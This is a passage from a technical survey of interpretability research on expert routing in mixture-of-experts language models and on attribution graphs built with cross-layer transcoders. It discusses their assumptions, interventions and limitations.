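A learned router is a linear map, so positions with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, confirmed this in five models. They also found that quite different vectors can lead to the same experts. The selection therefore depends largely on what the vector contains at that layer. In the first layer this is mostly the token itself, and attention then mixes in the context.

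An early open project, *OpenMoE* (2024), reported "context-independent specialization", meaning that a token goes to mostly the same experts regardless of the surrounding text. Newer models don't behave this way beyond the first layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran the word "apple" through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, once in an everyday sentence and once in computer code. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but the choice of experts diverged in later layers. The researchers suspect that OpenMoE's result differed because the model was not trained for long enough.

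*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the selected experts overlapped less when the word had different senses than when it had the same sense (p < 0.001), and the gap was wider in the middle layers.

Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, and recorded the top-scoring expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different paths. They also split each token's vector into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that does not. In the middle layers, information about the token's identity, its position and the language of the text was almost entirely in the part that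 does not affect the scores.

That agrees with *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which both found language-specific experts mainly in the early and late layers, with the middle layers largely shared across languages. The first study also steered the routers towards the experts that English text uses, which improved results in other languages.

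Topic also matters, even when the vocabulary is the same. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron inside every expert by how much it contributed on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, then kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons and samples from different domains shared 15–24%, with about 6% expected by chance. Most of the gap remained when they compared only tokens that occur in every domain. But multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same content shared only 35% of these neurons on average, so some apparent effects of topic may be effects of format.

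Routing may depend on phrasing as much as on content. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick collected solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 competition problems, and compared which experts these texts activated in three mixture-of-experts models. The sets of most-used experts for two solutions had a Jaccard index of about 0.6, whether different language models had solved the same problem or the same language model had solved different problems.

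### Do a few experts serve nearly everything?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that routing is far more centralised than this suggests. They grouped the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine subject areas and averaged the routing weights within each. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between the top experts for any two areas had an average Jaccard index of about 0.87. A "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer received up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

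By default they read the routing only at the last token of each question, which may well be the same piece of formatting every time. That would inflate the overlap. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) report a very different figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found a Jaccard index of 0.60 between the top experts for different languages, but only 0.19 between the top experts for languages and the top experts for tasks.

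A few experts can carry most of the routing weight even when most of the selected experts change with the subject. Suppose a model selects eight experts per token. Two run on every token with a weight of 0.3 each, and the other six are completely different for law and chemistry. The two constant experts carry 60% of the weight, but the sets selected for the two subjects have a Jaccard index of only 2/14, or 0.14.

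An expert's routing weight is an imperfect guide to what it contributes. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into features, and divided each feature's activity among the experts that produced it. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest-weighted expert had 23% of the routing weight on average, while the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of that feature's activity. One expert mostly drove features for Java, and another drove features for front-end web code. Most pairs of experts shared almost no features, but this is nearly inevitable when at least 85% of features have only one or two main contributors.

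*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) also describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers wrote test sentences for 30 experts based on such descriptions, and in most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. They also report that the experts did not run on 80% of control prompts, but this is weak evidence of specialization because an average OLMoE expert does not run on 87.5% of tokens anyway.

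### Disabling and forcing experts

All of this evidence is correlational, and the results of interventions are less tidy. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed active experts from OLMoE at one layer and one token at a time. In the layers they tested up to layer 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, equivalent to making the correct next token about 8% less probable. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats, equivalent to making that token about 35% less probable. How often an expert runs did not predict which removals would do the most damage in any of three models, and neither did three similar statistics.

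Replacing the router of a single deep layer with random selection also does surprisingly little harm. In *UniPool* (2026), it lowered average accuracy across five tasks by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

By contrast, Wang, Xu and colleagues disabled the standing committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time, and in the layers they highlight, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not try disabling the same number of other experts, so the drop may not be specific to the committee. Salomone and colleagues disabled up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model Command A+, and accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell by only about 11 points. The models and methods differ, and nobody has reconciled the two results.

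A few experts seem indispensable for reasons unrelated to topic. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attention heads in Qwen3-30B-A3B usually put most of their weight on the first token, but that this tendency disappeared when a handful of experts were removed.

Salomone and colleagues also ran the most direct test of modularity. Before disabling anything, they named six families of 16 experts each, for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge. A family counted as a module if disabling it hurt its own domain more than disabling 16 random experts did, and hurt every other domain at most a third as much. Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Disabling it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats, a sixfold increase in perplexity, and the loss on English, the next worst affected, by 0.43 nats. For Spanish and mathematics,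 the result depended on the test text or the measure. However, they appear to have disabled the same expert numbers in every layer, and experts with the same number in different layers have no special relation. The test could therefore miss modules whose experts have different numbers in different layers.

A model's recall of an individual fact can also depend on specific experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that in 69 of 381 cases, disabling the experts associated with a question left the model GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer it in any language.

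In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced chosen experts to run by adding a bias to the router scores. When they forced the clock-time experts to run on colons from Python type annotations, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output, compared with 2% when they forced random experts. Forcing the religion experts made religious words about seven times as probable as forcing random experts did, but barely changed the model's text. The bias gave the forced expert about 96% of the routing weight, whereas a top expert normally has about 42%. At a near-normal weight, the religion experts still made religious words about three times as probable.

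There is good evidence that experts act as modules for narrow functions, such as one use of a colon, but weak evidence that they do so for broad subjects such as mathematics. There is also good evidence that routing is stable for a core of heavily used experts and in the first layers, where it depends mostly on the token. A static graph of such a model would need to include the routers, that core and the many experts that only some inputs use.

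### Different experts, similar output

A layer's output can stay similar when one of its selected experts changes. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced one selected expert at a time with one that had just missed selection. As long as the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the layer's new output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the similarity, so the experts need not be near copies. If eight experts have equal weights and outputs of equal length at right angles to each other, replacing one expert still leaves a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875.

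In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models made by merging the weights of several specialised ones. Merging changed 26.5–54.3% of the expert selections. The new experts differed greatly from those they replaced, with even the most similar pair having an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. Yet the old and new selections, given the same input, produced outputs with an average similarity of 0.896–0.976. Random selections with the same weights and the same number of retained experts scored 0.112–0.147 lower, so the new experts compensated to some extent for the lost ones. Restoring the old selections did not reliably improve accuracy. The study compared routing between models rather than between prompts, so its results bear only indirectly on changes of context.

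Two other findings suggest how dissimilar experts could replace one another. *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (2026) found that the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE respond to small input changes in unrelated ways, so they are not copies. But *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that experts' average outputs lie in a space with relatively few dimensions, so a combination of some experts might approximate another. In layers with shared experts, the selection can matter even less, because the shared experts' output dominates the sum, as *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports.

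### Same experts, different computation

Very different inputs can also use nearly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a hard exam question and an article about Wimbledon, and its later layers used nearly the same experts to process both. The selections diverged only as the model generated its answer to the question. In another test, they kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but much more on generated text. A researcher who recorded routing only on prompts would have missed what the removed experts do.

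A router with 128 rows can respond to at most 128 independent directions in a vector that usually has thousands of dimensions. The vector can change in the remaining directions without affecting which experts that layer selects, but the selected experts still receive those changes. An English sentence and its Chinese translation could therefore pass through the same middle-layer experts even though their vectors differ.

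Each expert also has its own gates. Zhou and colleagues found that experts serving several domains contain neurons that are important for only one of those domains. The router does not determine which positions the attention heads read from, so two prompts routed to the same experts can still draw information from different positions.

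## What does an attribution graph for a single prompt hold fixed?

An attribution graph is much more detailed than a record of which experts ran, because it traces the computation on one prompt from feature to feature. Much of the current work builds on a method from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who tried it on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. To make the graph readable, they had to fix several things at their values on that prompt, including every attention pattern.

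### A readable substitute for the MLP blocks

Ameisen and colleagues thought that single neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to make good nodes, so they trained a substitute for the MLP blocks. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP block from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features in every layer, and each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP block and of all later ones.

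If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's features are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big).$$

JumpReLU passes on a value that is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

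Each feature therefore has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and several decoder vectors, which determine what it adds at each layer. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features. Since tanh levels off at 1, the second term comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

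The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets features write to later layers, which shortens the paths in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. The separate transcoders produced one path that passed through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT merged into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but could omit real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a toy model whose true computation was known. A CLT could replace several successive steps with a sum of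 one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs, and the usual penalties on active features could encourage this.

### From a substitute to an exact copy

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP blocks with the CLT and call the result the replacement model. It runs on any prompt, and its attention heads compute their patterns as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

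The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, which makes it unreliable for studying any one prompt, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, then fix the replacement's attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers the model divides by to rescale the residual stream) at the values recorded in that run. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate.

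The error terms give the local replacement model exactly the same activity and logits as the original, however bad the CLT is, so this match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen3 models, notes that the match holds only on the given input, since the error terms are specific to that input.

Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at and near one point but diverges further away. The comparison is fair, and it extends to a drawback of Taylor approximations, which is that you can't tell from the first few terms how far from that point you can safely go.

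### How strong is an edge?

The graph has nodes for the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge contribution from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the connection weight. Finding the connection weight means following every linear path from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$. At each layer along the way, the signal can stay where it is in the residual stream or pass through an attention head to another token position. For a path through a single head $h$, from position $i$ to position $j$, the connection weight is

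$$w_{s\to t} = A^h_{ji}\,\big(v_t^{\text{enc}\,\top}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s^{\text{dec}}\big),$$

if we ignore normalisation. The bracket is the same for every prompt, whereas the attention weight $A^h_{ji}$ comes from the prompt under study.

Suppose the bracket equals 0.5 and the source has an activity of 4. If the head gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.9, the connection weight is 0.45 and the edge contribution is 1.8. On another prompt, the source might be just as active but its position might get an attention weight of 0.1. The connection weight is then 0.05 and the contribution is 0.2, although no parameter has changed. Only the part of a connection that stays in the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt, and attempts to build a global graph start from that part.

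With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's total input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of the contributions from its incoming edges. The graph therefore accounts for all of that input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this property, noting that for a given input, transcoders and the fixed part of each attention head form a linear graph without any approximation.

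### Tracing an invented acronym

The 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

Ameisen and colleagues' graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right place in the acronym, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. The three paths lead to features for saying "DAG" and then to the output. Other features, active inside an acronym or after its opening N, also promote the answer.

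The researchers wrote the labels themselves, mostly after looking at texts that activate each feature. They also grouped similar features by hand. For example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, and all fed the same later features.

Before anyone can read such a graph, it needs heavy pruning, because even a short prompt can give millions of edges. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total arriving at the same node. In the resulting matrix $M$, the inputs to each node add up to 1. Adding up the paths of every length gives the influence of each node on every other:

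$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

As an invented example, suppose the output gets 75% of its input from the "say DAG" features and 25% directly from the "Digital" features, and "say DAG" gets 40% of its own input from "Digital". The influence of "Digital" on the output is then $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.55$.

The algorithm keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. The loss can be noticeable. For another acronym prompt, which ends in "IASG", the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. (Completeness is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from tokens and features in the graph and not from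 error terms or pruned nodes.)

In the "DAG" graph, the word "National" shows very little influence on the output. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the attention heads attend.

### What the graph takes for granted

| Part of the computation | In the local replacement model | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Fixed | Part of the connection weights, with no cause |
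| Normalisation denominators | Fixed | Part of the connection weights, with no cause |
| Error terms | Fixed | Nodes with no inputs |
| Active features | Free to change | Nodes with inputs |
| Inactive features | Free to switch on | Absent |

The graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain them, and this is its most serious omission. It shows that information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why any head at the end attended to "Digital".

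In some prompts, choosing where to attend is nearly the whole computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model picked 1945.

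The same problem would arise with the "Mary and John" prompt. An attribution graph would show "Mary" reaching the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads kept the name movers from copying "John".

Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and that they focused on case studies where attention was not the interesting part. Their published examples therefore don't show how often the method works in general.

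The graph treats gates in the MLP blocks differently. Take the two-path network from earlier, and suppose a transcoder has learned its two hidden units as features. With $c = 1$ and $x_1 = 8$, the graph would show the first unit receiving 8 from $x_1$ and 10 from the context, so we could see that the context had opened this path. The second unit is off, so the graph would omit both the unit and the edge from the context that switched it off. If an attention head had chosen between $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead, the context would not appear in the graph.

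The inactive features that an attribution graph leaves out can matter in practice. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" features are off and why. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin".

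The error terms can also dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled capitals, for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

### Do interventions agree with the graph?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

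In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of all the features in a group. Reversing the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features reduced the activity of a feature for saying "DA", as the graph predicts. But reversing the feature for saying "A" in second place had only a minor effect on the output until they made the intervention five times as strong. For each group, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

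A more systematic test used 20 prompts. The researchers ablated each feature in the graph in turn and measured how the activity of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean the predicted and measured effects were in the same order. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or feature activity did.

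When attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from their decoder and encoder vectors, so an experiment that measures this effect will almost always agree with the graph. A more meaningful test is whether the effect on the second feature passes on to a third as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the original model as a whole with the local replacement model by making the same small change in each and measuring how activity changed at later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew with every further layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. The researchers suspect that fixing the normalisation denominators causes this. Normalisation in the original model rescales a vector that has grown, but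 the local replacement model keeps using the same denominator. Larger CLTs did somewhat worse on this test, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better.

In their perturbation experiments, the researchers held the attention patterns fixed in the original model too. So the 0.72 and 0.8 measure how well the graph predicts a model that cannot change its routing. Of these figures, only the 50% next-token agreement comes from a test in which attention could respond. This is a gap in the evidence because the original model may well reroute after an intervention, as GPT-2 small did when its backup heads took over from the ablated name movers.

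Newer transcoders have improved only a little on the replacement score, a common measure of the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens rather than to error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for its new design, compared with 0.577 for separate transcoders in each layer. About 38% of the influence in the new design still starts at error terms.

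A higher replacement score also might not make the substitute behave more like the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built another substitute from the model's own neurons by keeping only the most active ones and adding a learned correction. Transcoders reconstructed individual MLP outputs about as well as this substitute did. But when each ran as a whole model, the transcoders' predictions were substantially further from the original's.

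### Why did the head attend there?

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to supply the missing explanation. Their method relies on the score that a head computes before softmax. For a query at position $q$ and a key at position $k$, the score is

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K ,$$

apart from a constant factor. A sparse autoencoder can write each of the two vectors as a sum of features, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features,

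$$a_i\, a_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j ,$$

with $i$ a feature at the query position and $j$ a feature at the key position. There are also terms for the constants and errors. Each term is the amount by which the pair raised or lowered the score. The researchers call these terms QK attributions.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, the signal between two distant layers can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. They avoided this by placing sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. With this change, edges through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret, or more specific to one prompt, than those in the original method.

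The "Aunt Sally" prompt now has a better explanation. The heads that copied "Sally" to the end responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by matching first-name features on "Sally" with features on "Aunt" for a title before a name. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped saying "Sally" and produced generic aunt names.

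This intervention required changing 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when the changed heads stop attending to "Sally". If so, freezing attention hides a change in routing that the intervention causes.

In the most interesting case for routing, Haiku is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It says yes, but says no when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both prompts, the decisive features received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", and small differences in that input did not explain the different answers.

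The difference was in which heads carried the information. One set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another set did so when they clashed. In the first set, pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the attention score and pairing it with "red" lowered it. In the second set, these effects were reversed. The researchers then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no.

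Here the choice of path largely determines the answer. Two ordinary attribution graphs would show "banana" leading to a judgement of "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other, without showing why. But the rule for choosing the path is in the fixed matrices $W_{QK}$. The same heads also appeared to distinguish the correct sum "18+5=23" from the incorrect "18+6=23", so the rule may apply well beyond this example, though the researchers call that conclusion preliminary.

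QK attributions explain a position's score, but softmax makes its attention weight depend on the other positions' scores too. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 3 and 1, so their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a pair of features contributes 2 to the first score, removing it makes the weights equal. With scores of 5 and 1, removing the same pair only lowers the first weight from 0.98 to 0.88. Explaining a weight therefore requires looking at the scores of all the positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other positions matter.

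Error terms also remain a problem. In the multiple-choice question, features for a correct answer drew attention to option B, and the researchers could change the model's answer to A or C by adding these features at that option. But error terms obscured most of how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

### Attention as part of the graph

Some newer methods replace the attention layers too. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute called Lorsa, which breaks the heads' work into smaller units that are easier to understand. It addresses what they call attention superposition, where the heads' work does not divide neatly into one behaviour per head.

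OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls a complete replacement model. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, the page *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets people draw attribution graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and see both the results of the routing and the reasons for it. Attention units have their own nodes, and selecting one shows the features and pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another.

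A substitute for attention introduces its own errors. Kamath and colleagues had also tried replacing attention layers, with a different design, but found that errors accumulated across layers until they dominated the graphs. The team therefore used sparse autoencoders instead.

One can also study queries and keys without drawing a full graph, as Franco and colleagues do with their tracing method, ACC++. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space shared by queries and keys into low-dimensional parts. A head gives a high score when the query and key line up within one of these parts. In large language models, the method found parts for categories of meaning and for binding, or keeping track of which items belong together.

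Another option is to train the model to have simpler routing. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this by making attention sparse after normal training. In ten attribution graphs, including some for IOI, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. However, the graphs describe the retrained model, which may not route information the way the original does.

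All these explanations start from the attention scores on particular prompts, and a head may behave differently on other prompts. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role on the prompt they are studying and do not expect that to be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic has since built to check this. Earlier tools showed how features behave across the full range of text, and this one is meant to do the same for attention heads.

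## Can many per-prompt graphs be merged into one?

Attribution graphs for different prompts share many features, but the edge between the same two features can be strong on one prompt and weak on another. Merging the graphs into one map of the model by averaging their edges may therefore give a strength that is wrong for both prompts. A global graph is meant to describe the connections between features on all inputs, so it needs edges whose strength does not depend on the prompt.

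### The part of an edge that never changes

Transcoders seem to supply such edges. As Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Insights*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that a transcoder splits an edge cleanly into two factors. If feature $s$ acts on a later feature $t$ at the same token position, its contribution is

$$a_s\,\big(v_s^{\text{dec}} \cdot v_t^{\text{enc}}\big).$$

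Unlike the activity $a_s$, the dot product does not depend on the input, so one can compute it for every pair of features without running the model on any text.

With a cross-layer transcoder, one first adds up the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} v_{s\to\ell}^{\text{dec}}\Big)\cdot v_t^{\text{enc}},$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features. Ameisen and colleagues call $V_{st}$ a virtual weight. It covers only signals that stay in the residual stream, so a graph of virtual weights omits everything that attention heads carry from one token to another.

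### Connections that are never used

Virtual weights are misleading even within the residual stream. Almost every pair of features in different layers has a nonzero one, because there are far more features than dimensions and their vectors can't all be at right angles. If the vectors pointed in random directions in a stream with 1,000 dimensions, an encoder vector and a decoder vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03. But among 10 million decoder vectors, nearly 8,000 would have a similarity above 0.1 with any given encoder vector by chance, and the closest match would reach about 0.16. A real connection of moderate strength could easily get lost among these chance matches.

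Two features that never fire together on real text can have a large virtual weight between them, even though that weight has no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In their 18-layer model, they listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Some links made sense, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many others had no clear relation to games.

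### Weighting by co-activation

One remedy is to check which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions. The first, expected residual attribution (ERA), averages the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ over a large sample of text, counting only tokens on which $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

Weak activity is often hard to interpret, so the second version, target-weighted ERA or TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

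$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The fraction is the average activity of the source, weighted by the activity of the target. If the two are never active together, the fraction is zero and the edge disappears. When the researchers re-ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them were interpretable, and the sensible ones from the first list remained.

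The drawback is that the graph now depends on a dataset. ERA is close to an average of all the attribution graphs for the sampled text, without the paths through attention. It can therefore blend different computations, as an averaged task circuit can.

The correction can also overwhelm the weights it is meant to correct. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 0.5 and an average activity of 0.4 when the target is active, while another has a virtual weight of 0.05 and an average activity of 20. Their TWERA values are 0.2 and 1, so the connection with a tenth of the weight gets a value five times as large. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that this makes the method sensitive to the choice of text.

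TWERA also handles inhibition badly, a less obvious flaw that Ameisen and colleagues mention only briefly. Like ERA, it weights connections by co-activation, so it gives the same value, zero, to a connection that never matters and to one that reliably switches its target off. This matters a great deal for routing, as the two-path network from earlier shows. Its context input $c$ has a weight of +10 to the first hidden unit and −10 to the second. The second unit is active only when $c = 0$, so the product of $c$ and that unit's activity is always zero, and both ERA and TWERA give the edge between them a value of zero. But that edge closes the second path. Without it, the network would output 10 instead of 8 for $x_1 = 8$, $x_2 = 2$ and $c = 1$.

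### Ten thousand sums

Another remedy is to study a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99, and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. They then graphed the plain virtual weights between those features and judged most of the edges interpretable.

The graph has three main kinds of feature. "Add" features detect one of the two numbers, or a property of it such as its last digit. "Lookup table" features detect a combination, for example a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. "Sum" features detect a property of the answer, such as ending in 5.

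The lookup features are there because a feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. If one part of the total comes from $a$ and the other from $b$, then

$$\mathrm{in}(1,4) + \mathrm{in}(2,3) = \mathrm{in}(1,3) + \mathrm{in}(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be above its threshold for both pairs on the left. But then it must also be above its threshold for at least one of the pairs on the right, which sum to 4 and 6. So no feature can go from the two numbers to a general sum in one step, and the lookup features provide the intermediate step.

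An attribution graph for 36+59 can contain only the lookup features that fire on that sum, whereas the global graph also contains the lookup features for other digits. This is the best example so far of a per-prompt graph that is part of a larger, stable graph.

A narrow domain helps in several ways. Its 2,931 features form about 4 million pairs, compared with 50 trillion for the largest transcoder of that model, so there are far fewer chance matches. Features that fire on such similar prompts are also more likely to fire together. Every prompt has the same layout, so the attention heads presumably do much the same job each time, bringing both numbers to the "=" sign, and leaving the heads out does less damage. A researcher can also describe a feature completely for this domain by plotting its activity on all 10,000 prompts, which is impossible for open-ended text.

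However, calling the edges "interpretable" is a judgement about how they look, and the researchers report addition interventions only for the prompt 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, as if both ended in 6, but the model answered 91.

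### How much can the weights explain alone?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured how many features one can describe from fixed weights in ordinary text. Their method, WeightLens, finds tokens and earlier features whose connections to a given feature are outliers. It reuses the descriptions of those earlier features, layer by layer, and produces a list of tokens that should activate the given feature. It then runs the tokens through the model and keeps those that do.

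This worked for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, the share dropped in the middle layers. The remaining features mostly depend on context, and they were also hard to describe with methods that use large amounts of text. So in the newer models, the fixed part of the graph determines what a feature responds to for about a third of features or fewer. These are the easier cases, where particular tokens activate the feature.

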